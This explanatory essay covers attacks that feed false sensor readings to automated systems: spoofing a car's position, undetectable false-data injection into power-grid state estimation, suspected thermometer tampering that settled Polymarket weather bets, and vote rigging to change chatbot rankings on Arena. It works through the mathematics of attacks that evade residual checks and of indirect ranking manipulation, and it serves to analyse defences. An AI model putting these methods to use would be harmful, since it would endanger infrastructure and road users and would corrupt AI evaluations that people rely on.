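A designer could limit how quickly a sensor's weight may rise, so that a brief problem with the laser doesn't leave the satellite receiver largely determining the car's position. The limit would make the position less accurate when the satellite signals are genuine. In the invented example, if the laser's error has risen to 10 metres and the satellite receiver's error is still 3, the limit would temporarily give the laser more weight than its accuracy justifies.

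| Satellite weight | Typical error with genuine signals | Shift from a false reading 1 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unchanged) | 9.0 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.5 (partly adjusted) | 5.2 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.92 (fully adjusted) | 2.9 m | 0.92 m |

Keeping the old weights makes the false reading nearly harmless but triples the ordinary error. The attacks usually took less than half a minute, so the limit would have to last at least half a minute, and a car entering fog would rely on its blurred laser throughout. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a limit.

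The car could instead treat a sudden shift in the weights as a warning and slow down. But ordinary noise left about one in seven of the stretches from the Sunnyvale drive vulnerable to a large take-over, so the car might slow down often. More accurate sensors would make vulnerable stretches rarer, though Shen and colleagues thought that accuracy would require a substantial technical breakthrough.

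### Checking the position against the road

A camera that sees the lane lines can detect whether the car is leaving its lane, even if it can't locate the car on the map. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build a defence called LD³. It compares the position fused from the car's sensors with the lane lines and, if the two don't match, stops the car within its lane. On recorded drives, it detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched a lane boundary and raised no false alarms. An older type of check, which predicts the car's movement from its controls, did little better than guessing.

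The camera works as a check because Apollo's fusion doesn't use the lane lines. If it did, an attack might succeed precisely when the camera was inaccurate, and the check would fail along with the filter. The researchers excluded simultaneous attacks on positioning and lane detection, which they considered too difficult at the time. They tested an attacker who knew how LD³ worked and tried to avoid detection, and found that LD³ still kept the car from moving far enough to reach the attacker's goal.

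LD³ needs lane lines, which are missing at many junctions. Of 1,813 starting points for an attack, only 15 led to success on a stretch without lines, so Shen, Luo and colleagues estimate that LD³ could cover 99.2% of attempts. This estimate assumes that attackers can't choose when a take-over happens. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues published an attack timed to the car's motion, including turns and starts from a standstill. These are common at junctions, so LD³'s coverage against that attack could be lower.

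Gradual attacks are also hard to detect with checks that judge one reading at a time. A drift of 5 centimetres a second looks like noise from one second to the next but adds up to 3 metres in a minute. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes many small steps in the same direction as much harder to detect than cruder attacks. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) therefore propose tracking how the disagreement between satellite and motion data changes over time.

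This doesn't help if the false route agrees with the car's real movements and the road network. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) argues that such a route can evade numerical checks entirely. It proposes checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data, such as a turn, matches what the car's cameras show. An attacker would then need a false route that also matches the camera images.

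### Authenticated signals

Cryptographic signatures would let a receiver reject forged satellite signals. In 2020, Shen, Won and colleagues thought this defence would require major changes to both satellites and receivers. It would also leave cars open to replay attacks, in which someone records genuine signals and broadcasts them again. A receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive, so a delayed signal can give a false position even if its signature is valid.

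Car makers can add other protections without waiting for new satellites. *SoK* lists comparing several receivers, using independent physical references, and linking receivers to motion sensors, all of which make a consistent deception harder. Neither these measures nor signatures protect the laser scanner.

### A limited safe mode

A car can switch to a mode that needs less information, as a middle option between driving normally and stopping abruptly. LD³ does this when bringing the car to a halt. It steers using a mixture of the camera's lane position and the fused map position, and gives less weight to whichever source would move the car further sideways. The weights therefore depend on how much harm a source could do as well as how accurate it seems. If an attacker falsifies one source to push the car sideways, that source has less influence the harder they push. In tests with a full-sized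 vehicle platform, the car stopped near the centre of its lane.

Stopping in the lane still blocks traffic. As Shen, Won and colleagues point out, a car that has lost its map position can't reliably find the hard shoulder, so even a perfect detector could leave it stopped on a motorway. They would prefer a system that corrects the false position, but the correction would also have to combine several sensors, and one of them could take over in the same way.

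*D-SLAMSpoof* proposes a defence that keeps the car moving for longer. It compares the direction and speed calculated from the laser with those from the motion sensors, and switches to the motion sensors when the two disagree too much. An outsider can't easily falsify the motion sensors by radio or laser, but their errors build up over time. If a sensor overstates sideways acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. After about 13 seconds, the error would be large enough for the car to leave a local road. That may be enough time to brake, but it often isn't enough to reach a safe place to park.

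## Power grids: cross-checked meters and false readings that pass the check

A self-driving car has only a few sources of position to compare, but a power grid can have more than a thousand meters. The laws of electricity relate their readings, so a control centre can check most of them against others. Falsifying one meter by a large amount will usually set off an alarm, but someone who knows how the readings are related can falsify several so that they still agree.

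### Estimating the state of a grid

Grid operators need to know where electricity is flowing before they make decisions such as raising a power station's output so that the grid can survive a breakdown elsewhere. Their meters measure the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving the network at each bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. A computer uses these readings to work out the state of the grid, which consists mainly of the voltage angle at each bus. The angle is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. The computer can then use the angles to calculate the flow on every line, including lines without a meter.

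In a common simplified version, the DC power flow model, the readings z depend on the state x through

z = Hx + e,

where H is a matrix that follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is the meters' errors. There are normally more meters than unknown angles, so no state fits all the readings exactly. The computer picks the estimate x̂ by weighted least squares. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values that x̂ implies, after dividing each square by the variance of that meter's error. Accurate meters therefore count for more, as accurate sensors do in a car.

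A residual is the difference between a reading and the value the overall estimate implies for it. If the total of the residuals is too large, the computer raises an alarm.

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, which is really 10, and each has a typical error of 1. An operator who accepts a false alarm 5% of the time sets the threshold for the sum of squared residuals at 5.99. (The figure comes from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because three readings of one unknown leave two to spare.)

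| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squares | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 10, 10, 13 | 11 | −1, −1, 2 | 6 | yes, narrowly |
| 10, 13, 13 | 12 | −2, 1, 1 | 6 | yes, narrowly |
| 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |

After an alarm, a standard procedure removes the reading with the largest residual and estimates again. If one meter is false, this removes its reading of 13 and restores the right answer. If two are false, it removes the correct reading of 10 and produces an estimate of 13, with residuals of zero. Engineers have known for decades that bad readings that agree with each other can make a good one look worst, and they developed better ways to identify the bad ones. But those methods also start only after an alarm, and three false readings of 13 don't trigger one.

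### A meter with nothing to check it

A second quantity, whose true value is 20, has only one meter. The best-fitting estimate always equals that meter's reading, so the residual is always zero, and a false reading of 50 passes the check as easily as a true reading of 20. The operator has four meters for two unknowns, but both spare meters measure the first quantity.

Giving the meter less weight doesn't help. If its typical error is 10 instead of 1, least squares divides its squared residual by 100. But no other reading gives any information about the second quantity, so the meter still completely determines the estimate, which changes by one unit for every unit the meter's reading changes.

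Power engineers call such a meter critical, and it can be hard to spot in a network. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) gives a small example with five buses and six meters. Four meters measure the flows from bus 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3, and two measure the power entering at buses 3 and 4. Bus 1 is the reference, so there are four unknown angles and two spare readings.

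The power entering at bus 4 must equal the sum of the two flows leaving it, and all three are metered, so their readings can be checked against one another. The reading at bus 3 can be checked less directly, through three of the flows. The meter on the line from bus 1 to bus 2 has no such check, because the other five readings depend only on differences among the angles at buses 2 to 5, not on how far those angles are from the angle at bus 1. Falsifying that meter therefore shifts all four estimated angles by the same amount without changing any residual.

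### False readings that fit the grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to construct false readings that the alarm can't detect. Let a be the list of amounts the attacker adds to the readings, and let c be the change in the estimated state that the attacker wants. If a = Hc, the control centre receives

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e.

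These are exactly the readings that honest meters would have sent if the state had been x + c and their errors had been the same. The computer therefore estimates x̂ + c, and the residuals are

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

as they were before the attack. If the honest readings would have passed, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Adding 3 to all three meters in the earlier example is the simplest case, with c = 3.

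In Bi and Zhang's network, an attacker who wants to raise the estimated angle at bus 3 by one unit has to change two readings, lowering the reported flow from bus 5 to bus 3 by 1 and raising the reported power entering at bus 3 by 2. The computer then estimates that bus 3 is sending one more unit of power towards bus 5 and one more to bus 2 over an unmetered line. The other four readings don't depend on the angle at bus 3, so they remain consistent with the false estimate.

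If those two meters went silent instead, the operator could no longer calculate the angle at bus 3. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) proves that, in general, the smallest undetectable attack falsifies the smallest "critical set", a group of meters without which the operator can't calculate every angle. The operator would notice missing readings, though, and would know that part of the estimate was missing.

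An attacker can also distort the estimate somewhat without satisfying a = Hc exactly, because the alarm has to tolerate ordinary errors. With the three meters, changing one reading from 10 to 12.9 moves the estimate by almost 1 and gives a sum of squares of 5.6, which is under the threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) call this a generalised attack in their longer article of the same title. If the attacker's meters don't allow an exact attack, the threshold limits the error the attacker can cause.

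### How many meters it takes

Liu and colleagues simulated their attacks on five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. Falsifying four meters was enough to cause some undetected error in every grid. The largest grid has 1,122 meters, and an ordinary PC found four that would work in about a tenth of a second. The search method doesn't guarantee finding the smallest possible number of meters.

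The number is small because most buses connect to only a few others, so most entries in H are zero. To make a bus at the end of a single line appear to use more power, an attacker has to change four readings, however large the rest of the grid is: one at that bus, one at its neighbour and one at each end of the line between them.

| What the attacker can do or wants | 118 buses, 490 meters | 300 buses, 1,122 meters |
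|---|---|---|
| Choose any meters, and accept any error | 4 meters | 4 meters |
| Choose any meters, and set one angle without changing the others | under 35 meters | under 40 meters |
| Use a random 30% of the meters, and accept any error | about a 10% chance | about a 60% chance |

An attacker typically needed to control about ten meters to set one particular angle, and between 55 and 140 to set ten angles in the largest grid. In any grid with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters can always construct an undetectable attack. In the five-bus network, any three of the six meters are enough.

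The four-meter result shows only that an attacker can make the estimate wrong somewhere, possibly at an unimportant bus on the edge of the grid. To steer a particular decision, an attacker must shift specific voltage angles by specific amounts, which usually takes more meters and may require some in well-protected places.

### What the attacker has to know

To calculate Hc, the attacker has to know H, which depends on which lines are in service and what their electrical properties are. Normally only the control centre has this information, and it changes often because of maintenance and faults.

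Suppose the unmetered line between buses 2 and 3 is out of service and the attacker doesn't know it. They lower one reading by 1 and raise the other by 2, as before. But bus 3 now connects only to bus 5, so the power entering at bus 3 must equal the flow to bus 5. The false readings disagree by 1 for each unit of the intended shift, so a large shift will set off the alarm.

The attacker also has to reach the meters, many of which are inside guarded substations, or alter the readings on the way to the control centre. People usually take part in the decisions that follow, so experienced staff may notice that something looks wrong. The DC model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, so an attack based on it may have less effect on software that uses the full equations.

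Liu and colleagues described the threat more cautiously in the second version of their paper. In 2009 they warned of possible catastrophic effects and said that grid security had to be revisited. In 2011 they concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit the attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". The mathematics had not changed, but in the later conclusion they gave more attention to what an attacker would first have to obtain.

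Some evidence goes beyond simulated grids. Bi and Zhang cite an experiment on a state-of-the-art control-centre estimator, in which an attack biased a result by more than 50% of its normal value without raising an alarm. That program, at least, missed the kind of attack that the simplified model misses, but the experiment doesn't show how an attacker would get false readings into a working control centre. Bi and Zhang also cite studies showing that false readings could manipulate electricity prices. This gives an attacker a motive other than causing a blackout, and the manipulation would work only if nobody noticed it.

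Attackers have broken into control systems outside the power grid. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) describes a case from Queensland, Australia, in 2000, when someone took over a sewage system's valve controllers and released a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. That attacker operated the valves directly, whereas one who injects false data leaves the machinery alone and relies on the operator to take the wrong action.

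### Choosing which meters to secure

An operator can block these attacks without securing every meter. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of "basic measurements", which are just enough readings to determine the grid's whole state, is necessary and sufficient. The remaining meters can stay unprotected because their correct readings can be calculated from the secured ones.

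In the five-bus network, the four line meters form such a set. They determine all four angles, and therefore the power entering at buses 3 and 4. If an attacker falsifies the meters at those buses, their readings no longer match the values implied by the secured line meters, and the residuals change.

Which meters the operator secures matters more than how many. If the operator secures five of the six but leaves out the meter on the line from bus 1 to bus 2, an attacker who reaches that meter can still shift all four estimated angles by any amount. Securing fewer meters would have protected the estimate if the operator had chosen the right ones.

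Full protection requires at least as many secured meters as there are unknowns. In the largest test grid, that means securing about 300 of the 1,122 meters, and each of those 300 may need guards, cameras or a tamper-proof connection. Bi and Zhang therefore look for the cheapest way to protect only the angles that matter most, such as those at buses supplying a major city. They prove that a set of secured meters protects an angle if and only if the operator could calculate that angle from those meters alone. In their five-bus example, protecting the angle at bus 4 takes two meters (on the lines from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4), and protecting the angle at bus 3 takes three.

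Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, and Bi and Zhang estimate that one of their earlier methods might take years on a grid with 57 buses. Their new approximate method handles 300 buses in seconds and comes close to the best answer in their tests. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* also offers a fast approximate method for choosing meters. A planner can wait days for an answer, but the order of installation matters a great deal. If the operator secures the meters in a random order over several years, many angles may remain exposed until near the end. Bi and Zhang's method can extend the protected part of the grid step by step.

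A residual check tests only whether the readings fit together, so an operator can also test whether the resulting state is plausible. *Protection Against Graph-Based False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems* (2023) combines the two approaches. Its detector measures how sharply the estimated values differ between connected buses. It then looks for the smallest set of buses to secure so that even the best remaining attack would exceed the detector's threshold. This could reduce the cost of protection. However, a real emergency can also produce an unusual state, so a detector that rejects unusual states might fail when the operator most needs the estimate.

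### Separate measuring devices

Operators can also install devices that measure voltage angles directly. A phasor measurement unit, or PMU, records the state at its location 6 to 60 times a second and uses GPS to synchronise its clock with those of other PMUs. A well-placed PMU provides a cross-check for a critical meter that has none. Yang, Jiang and colleagues write in *PMU Placement in Electric Transmission Networks for Reliable State Estimation* that replacing all the older meters would cost too much. Operators therefore again have to choose locations.

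PMUs are vulnerable to clock errors because they measure an angle by timing the voltage wave. On a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. False satellite signals of the kind that could misdirect a car might also cause clock errors in a PMU. If several units rely on the same signals, their readings could all be wrong in the same direction and still agree.

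Even with a second device, the operator can't tell which reading is false. If the original meter for the second quantity reads 20 and a new one reads 26, the estimate is 23, the residuals are −3 and 3, and the alarm goes off, but either device could be wrong. A third device would identify the false reading, provided the attacker controls only one of the three.

### How many false sensors an estimator can survive

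Fawzi and colleagues worked out how far this reasoning extends. They consider a system whose state changes over time according to known linear equations and is measured by p sensors. An attacker controls q of the sensors and can make them report anything. The owner wants to recover the exact state without knowing which sensors the attacker controls.

Recovery is impossible if half or more of the sensors are false. If four meters measure the same quantity and read 10, 10, 13 and 13, the owner can't tell which pair is false. With p sensors, the largest number of false ones that any method can always correct is therefore ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, the largest whole number below p/2. That is one for three or four sensors, and two for five.

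Many systems tolerate fewer. A system can tolerate q corrupted sensors exactly when any two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation period. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors. The attacker can make half of these report what they would show in the other state. Then q sensors match one state, q match the other, and the rest match both, so the readings don't show which state is real.

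By this condition, the earlier system with three meters on one quantity and one on the other can't correct any false sensors, although p is four, because a change in only the second quantity changes the reading of only one sensor. Taking more readings from that sensor doesn't help, because the attacker can falsify all of them. Taking readings over time does help if the second quantity later affects the first, since the three good meters will then show its influence. With n state variables, however, readings after the first n time steps can't raise the number of false sensors the system can correct.

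Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every system reaches the maximum of ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ after n steps. "Almost every" means that if someone chose the numbers in the equations at random from a continuous range, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. The numbers in a real grid's equations aren't random, and many of them are zero, which makes exceptions much more likely.

Fawzi and colleagues tested their method on a 14-bus grid with 35 sensors, for which the formula allows up to 17 false ones. Thirty-four of the sensors measure power, and the other measures a generator's rotor angle. The power readings presumably depend only on differences between angles, as five of the six readings did in Bi and Zhang's network, so the grid's state can't be recovered without the rotor angle sensor. Fawzi and colleagues exempted that sensor from attack. Without the exemption, recovery could not have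 been guaranteed with even one false sensor.

With that sensor safe, their method recovered the state in all 200 simulations when the attacker controlled up to four others, and in more than 90% when the attacker controlled up to 12. But the simulations picked the attacked sensors at random. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of the 118-bus grid, an attacker could succeed with four well-chosen meters but usually failed with a random 30% of them. The two sets of simulations used different models and meters, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

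The ideal method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. This is NP-hard too, so Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the absolute discrepancies. For several readings of a single quantity, this gives the median, so readings of 10, 10 and 13 give 10, while least squares gives 11. In general, the faster method may correct fewer false sensors than the ideal one. Even checking how many false sensors a given system can tolerate is hard, because the simple way may require testing every subset of sensors, and 35 sensors have about 34 billion subsets.

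The theorems also assume that uncompromised sensors are perfectly accurate, that the owner knows the system's equations and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that gaining control of a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the system's state.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that an owner can't avoid the limit by trying to control the system safely without working out its exact state. If a control rule can bring the system back to rest fast enough whatever an attacker does to any q sensors, the readings must already contain enough information to recover the state despite q false sensors. The owner can sometimes raise the limit by adding a local controller that changes how the system behaves, so that each part of the state affects more sensors. This controller needs direct readings that the attacker can't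 alter, such as readings over a wired connection, so the owner still has to secure some measurements.

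## The Paris airport thermometer: a little-guarded sensor that settled large bets

The owner of a sensor usually protects it only as well as its original users need. A new use for the readings can later give strangers a reason to falsify them. This appears to have happened in April 2026 to a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, outside Paris. Météo-France, the national weather service that runs the station, suspects tampering, and the suspected motive is a series of winning bets on the temperature. Nobody has confirmed the method, and no arrest, charge or court finding has become public.

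### A bet settled by one station

The bets were on Polymarket, an American website where people trade contracts on real events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If traders consider an event 20% likely, its contract costs about 20 cents, as Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* explains. Traders could bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

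A fixed rule took the day's highest reading at the airport station and paid the people who had bet on that temperature. According to Zonebourse, the rule seems not to have averaged readings from several stations or included a human check. Although it wasn't a learned model, an outsider could steer it through its input, just as they could a lender's score or a car's estimate of its position.

The station's reading alone settled the bets, but its keeper guarded it lightly. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) describes a fence one metre high beside a public road, with no camera pointing at the station. One of Polymarket's administrators had claimed that airport stations were better guarded than others.

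Using the daily maximum also helped an attacker. A single false high reading could set the maximum, regardless of the true readings before and after it, whereas someone would have to heat the thermometer for hours to raise a daily average by several degrees.

### Two warm evenings

On 6 April the temperature at the airport stayed around 18 °C all afternoon. Shortly before 6 p.m. traders put the chance that 18 °C would be the day's high at 95%, according to Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*. Within about an hour the reading rose about 4 degrees in 12 minutes, to about 22 °C, then dropped again. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that one user won $14,000. According to Antena 3, the account was two days old and had staked only a few tens of dollars. Euronews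 (2026) gives a profit of almost €30,000, close to the combined winnings from both evenings.

The second jump, on 15 April, was larger. The reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader called "xX25Xx" had bet $119 that the high would not be 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was about 20 times the trader's usual stake. The trader later deleted the account.

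These figures imply that the trader bought about 21,500 contracts for just over half a cent each. The price was low because the day seemed to be over and nearly everyone was sure of the result. If the contracts had cost 50 cents each, a $119 stake would have earned a profit of only $119. An attacker who can change a reading therefore profits most when honest traders are best informed, because a false result is then cheapest to bet on.

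People bet about $1.4 million on the contracts for the two days. Each day's total was more than double the usual daily amount bet on Paris temperatures that month.

### How strong the suspicion is

Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data. It has not said what the technicians found. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation.

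The bets alone don't prove tampering. The station's readings are public and arrive every minute, so a fast trader could have seen the temperature start to climb and bought cheap contracts before others reacted. But Bubblemaps, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found that the trader on 15 April had bought shortly before the jump, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Someone who bought first was either very lucky or expected the reading to rise. Luck is a poor explanation because the same station recorded a second jump nine days after the first, again in the evening and again with a large win.

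The popular story that someone heated the thermometer with a hairdryer is a guess. Weather enthusiasts and bettors suggested it on internet forums, along with a lighter, a laser and boiling water. The meteorologist Paul Marquis thinks a heating device is the most plausible explanation, but nobody has reported seeing one.

### A new payoff behind an old fence

Airports need these readings for safety. Air traffic controllers use them to choose runways and space out aircraft, and pilots use them for take-offs and landings. For those purposes, Météo-France mainly had to protect the station against faults and bad weather, because a stranger had little to gain by warming the thermometer for ten minutes. Polymarket's contracts let strangers earn thousands of dollars by doing so. The contracts required no change to the station, which still had a metre-high fence.

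According to Ta Nea, the maximum penalty under French law is seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine. For a gambler who cares only about the fine and treats a euro as worth a dollar, a win of $21,398 is worth the risk if the chance of paying the full fine is below about 7%. If the bets were ten times as large and the fence, the law and the thermometer stayed the same, the risk would be worth taking up to a chance of about 71%.

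A winner's profit comes from other people's stakes, so the incentive to tamper grows with the market. Weather and climate betting on Kalshi, Polymarket's rival, grew by 500% to $1.1 billion, according to Carter (2026) in *Les paris climatiques gagnent en popularité sur les marchés de prédiction*. Weather services may not know which of their stations are used to settle these bets, and they receive no money from the betting to pay for better protection. Bets on chatbot rankings create a similar motive to falsify votes.

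### How people noticed

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both jumps to Météo-France. So did the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, whose firm certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport. This kind of insurance pays out when a reading meets a set condition, without proof of loss. A false reading could therefore trigger a false claim, so Hallali was already watching the station closely. The insurance payouts and the bets both depended on Météo-France's thermometer, but the insurers had also paid someone to check it.

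Three features of the data looked wrong:

- The temperature rose very quickly, at a time of day when the air normally cools.
- No neighbouring station recorded the jump. On 6 April the surrounding stations stayed near 18 °C, and Clubic reports that they showed no change in wind or humidity that could explain warmer air arriving.
- Humidity at the airport station fell abruptly on 15 April.

The fall in humidity suggests that something warmed the air around the instruments. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. If the air started at 60%, warming it from 16.9 to 21.9 °C would bring it down to about 44%. A fault in the thermometer alone would not lower the humidity, and steam from boiling water would raise it. A natural gust of warm, dry air could also have caused the fall, but the neighbouring stations make a natural cause unlikely.

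The airport station had nearby stations to check it against, unlike a critical meter on a power grid. People compared the readings within hours, but the settlement rule used only the airport station. Infoclimat's members noticed the first jump on the evening of 6 April, yet the bets were still settled on that station's readings nine days later. Such reports might have had some effect if there had been a waiting period before payment and someone with the authority to act on them.

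### Taking the median of several stations

Polymarket could have used several stations. Suppose five stations report daily highs of 17, 17, 18, 18 and 22 °C. The maximum is 22, the mean is 18.4 and the median (the middle value when the readings are in order) is 18. The table shows what happens as an attacker falsifies more stations.

| Readings (false ones in bold) | Maximum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
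| 17, 17, 18, 18, 18 | 18 | 17.6 | 18 |
| 17, 17, 18, 18, **22** | 22 | 18.4 | 18 |
| 17, 17, 18, 18, **40** | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| 17, 17, 18, **22**, **22** | 22 | 19.2 | 18 |
| 17, 17, **22**, **22**, **22** | 22 | 20 | 22 |

One false station can shift the mean by any amount, but the median of five stations stays within the range of the honest readings even if two are false. Only two of the five readings can lie below the median, so it can't be higher than all three honest ones, and for the same reason it can't be lower than all three. Three false stations form a majority and can move the median outside that range. A false majority also defeats any method of correcting false sensors on a power grid.

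For these bets, a median within the range of the honest readings may not be enough. If four honest stations read 17, 17, 18 and 18, whoever controls the fifth can make the median 18 by reporting 22, or 17 by reporting 10. That difference may decide a contract on a single degree. But the attacker can no longer produce an outcome that traders consider almost impossible, so the profit would be closer to double the stake than to 180 times the stake.

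Missing readings also weaken the median. If an attacker cuts the power to two of the five stations and the rule uses the remaining three, the median can withstand only one false reading. The rule could instead postpone settlement until all five report, but then someone could delay a payment by disabling one station.

Averaging over time is another option, and it works even with a single station. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling its contracts on seven cryptocurrencies by a time-weighted average price to limit manipulation (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). A similar rule for temperature might use the day's highest hourly average. Suppose the reading on 15 April climbed steadily from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes and fell back steadily over the next five, with no other change in that hour. The jump would add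 only 0.7 degrees to the hourly average, bringing it to 17.6, below the afternoon's peak of 18.8. To bring the hourly average close to 22, an attacker would have to keep heating the thermometer beside a public road for about an hour.

### Honest differences and shared providers

Weather stations also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. A thermometer near a runway may read higher on a sunny day than one in a park, and a shower can cool one suburb and miss the next. A rule that rejected every station whose reading differed too much from its neighbours' would sometimes reject a correct one. The rule could allow for each station's usual difference from the others, but unusual local weather would still cause false alarms. Using the median reading avoids having to decide which readings are false.

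If bets were settled on the median of five stations, traders would have to forecast a slightly different quantity, because the median is not the temperature at any fixed place. The difference hardly matters for a bet, as long as everyone knows the definition in advance. It would matter a great deal to a pilot, who needs the temperature on the runway even if the rest of the region is cooler. The airport therefore has to guard the station or put a second thermometer beside it.

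Five stations also protect a bet less well if a single failure can affect them all. Suppose Météo-France runs all five and sends their readings through one database. A person with a hairdryer would still have to visit three of them to control the median, but an intruder in the database or a processing error could change all five readings at once. Whether sources are independent therefore depends on the kind of failure. Using other providers would help, though a privately owned thermometer in a back garden may be even easier to reach than the one at the airport.

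### What changed afterwards

On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts on readings from Le Bourget, another airport near the city. Ta Nea reports that the company made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts. The new rule still relies on one source, and Aakash Gupta, who analyses prediction markets, told readers that one exposed data point had replaced another, according to Clubic. At Charles de Gaulle, someone fitted a small padlock to the door of the instrument shelter.

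On 16 July the head of France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), its statement on the order, mentions weather sensors that "may have been hacked" and says the thermometer case showed that Polymarket did not check its users' identities. An AFP report, Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique*, says the decision itself also mentioned the suspected manipulation.

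The regulator's legal argument for the block was that the site, by displaying live odds, advertised gambling that France had not authorised. The dispute began before the thermometer case. Polymarket had stopped accepting bets from France in November 2024 after a formal notice, and ANJ's *Prediction market platforms* (2026) had called such sites illegal in February, before either temperature jump. CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* (2026) claims that the thermometer case triggered the block, but the case probably strengthened the regulator's argument rather than being the main reason for the order.

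Polymarket (2026) announced on 21 August that it had filed a petition against the block. Mint's *Polymarket has its sights set on breaking into Europe* reports that French visitors to the site see only a notice with the words "Illegal website".

The block does little to protect the thermometer. People in other countries can still bet on the temperature in Paris, and they need only an accomplice in France who can reach the station. Identity checks would be more useful because police could then trace a suspicious win to a person. This would raise the risk for attackers at every station that settles a bet, including those whose owners have never heard of Polymarket. An attacker could still ask someone else to place the bet, however.

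## Votes and blocks: rankings built from crowd reactions

The Paris bets depended on a single thermometer. Rankings built from crowd reactions combine thousands or millions of votes, likes or blocks, so each one has little weight. But anyone with an account can react, often many times, and a false vote takes almost no effort or money.

Arena, a website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI chatbots by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The site then reveals their names. A high rank is valuable publicity for a chatbot's maker. Outsiders can have a stake too. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, points out that Polymarket offers a bet on which company will lead Arena's text ranking on 31 December 2026.

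### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It gives each chatbot i a score θi and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(θj − θi)).

Two chatbots with the same score each win half the time. A lead of one unit means winning 73% of the time, and two units 88%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so Arena fixes one chatbot's score and measures the rest against it. Arena also stretches the scale for publication, so that a lead of 10 points means winning about 51.4% of the time.

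The scores fit best when each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A vote therefore affects the scores in proportion to how far it departs from the prediction. When a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, a win is 0.05 above the prediction and a loss is 0.95 below it, so one upset offsets about 19 expected wins.

### Moving a third chatbot

A vote between two chatbots can also change the rank of a third. In an invented example, each pair of chatbots among A, B and C has been compared 100 times. A and B tied 50 to 50, A beat C 70 to 30, and B beat C 72 to 28. An attacker who wants A to lead then adds three false votes for C over B. The table gives the scores, with C fixed at zero.

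| Votes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes only | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0 |
| Plus three false votes for C over B | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0 |

A overtakes B, although nobody cast another vote on A. The false votes make B look weaker. They make A look slightly weaker too, because half of A's record is an even split with B, but A loses less than B. Three false votes for A over B would also have put A ahead, so the indirect route takes no more false votes here than the direct one.

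*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who vote only when the target chatbot appears with "omnipresent" attackers who vote in every comparison. Voting in every comparison is useful to an attacker because the target seldom appears. On a site with 190 chatbots and random pairings, each chatbot takes part in about 1% of comparisons.

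### Recognising the chatbots

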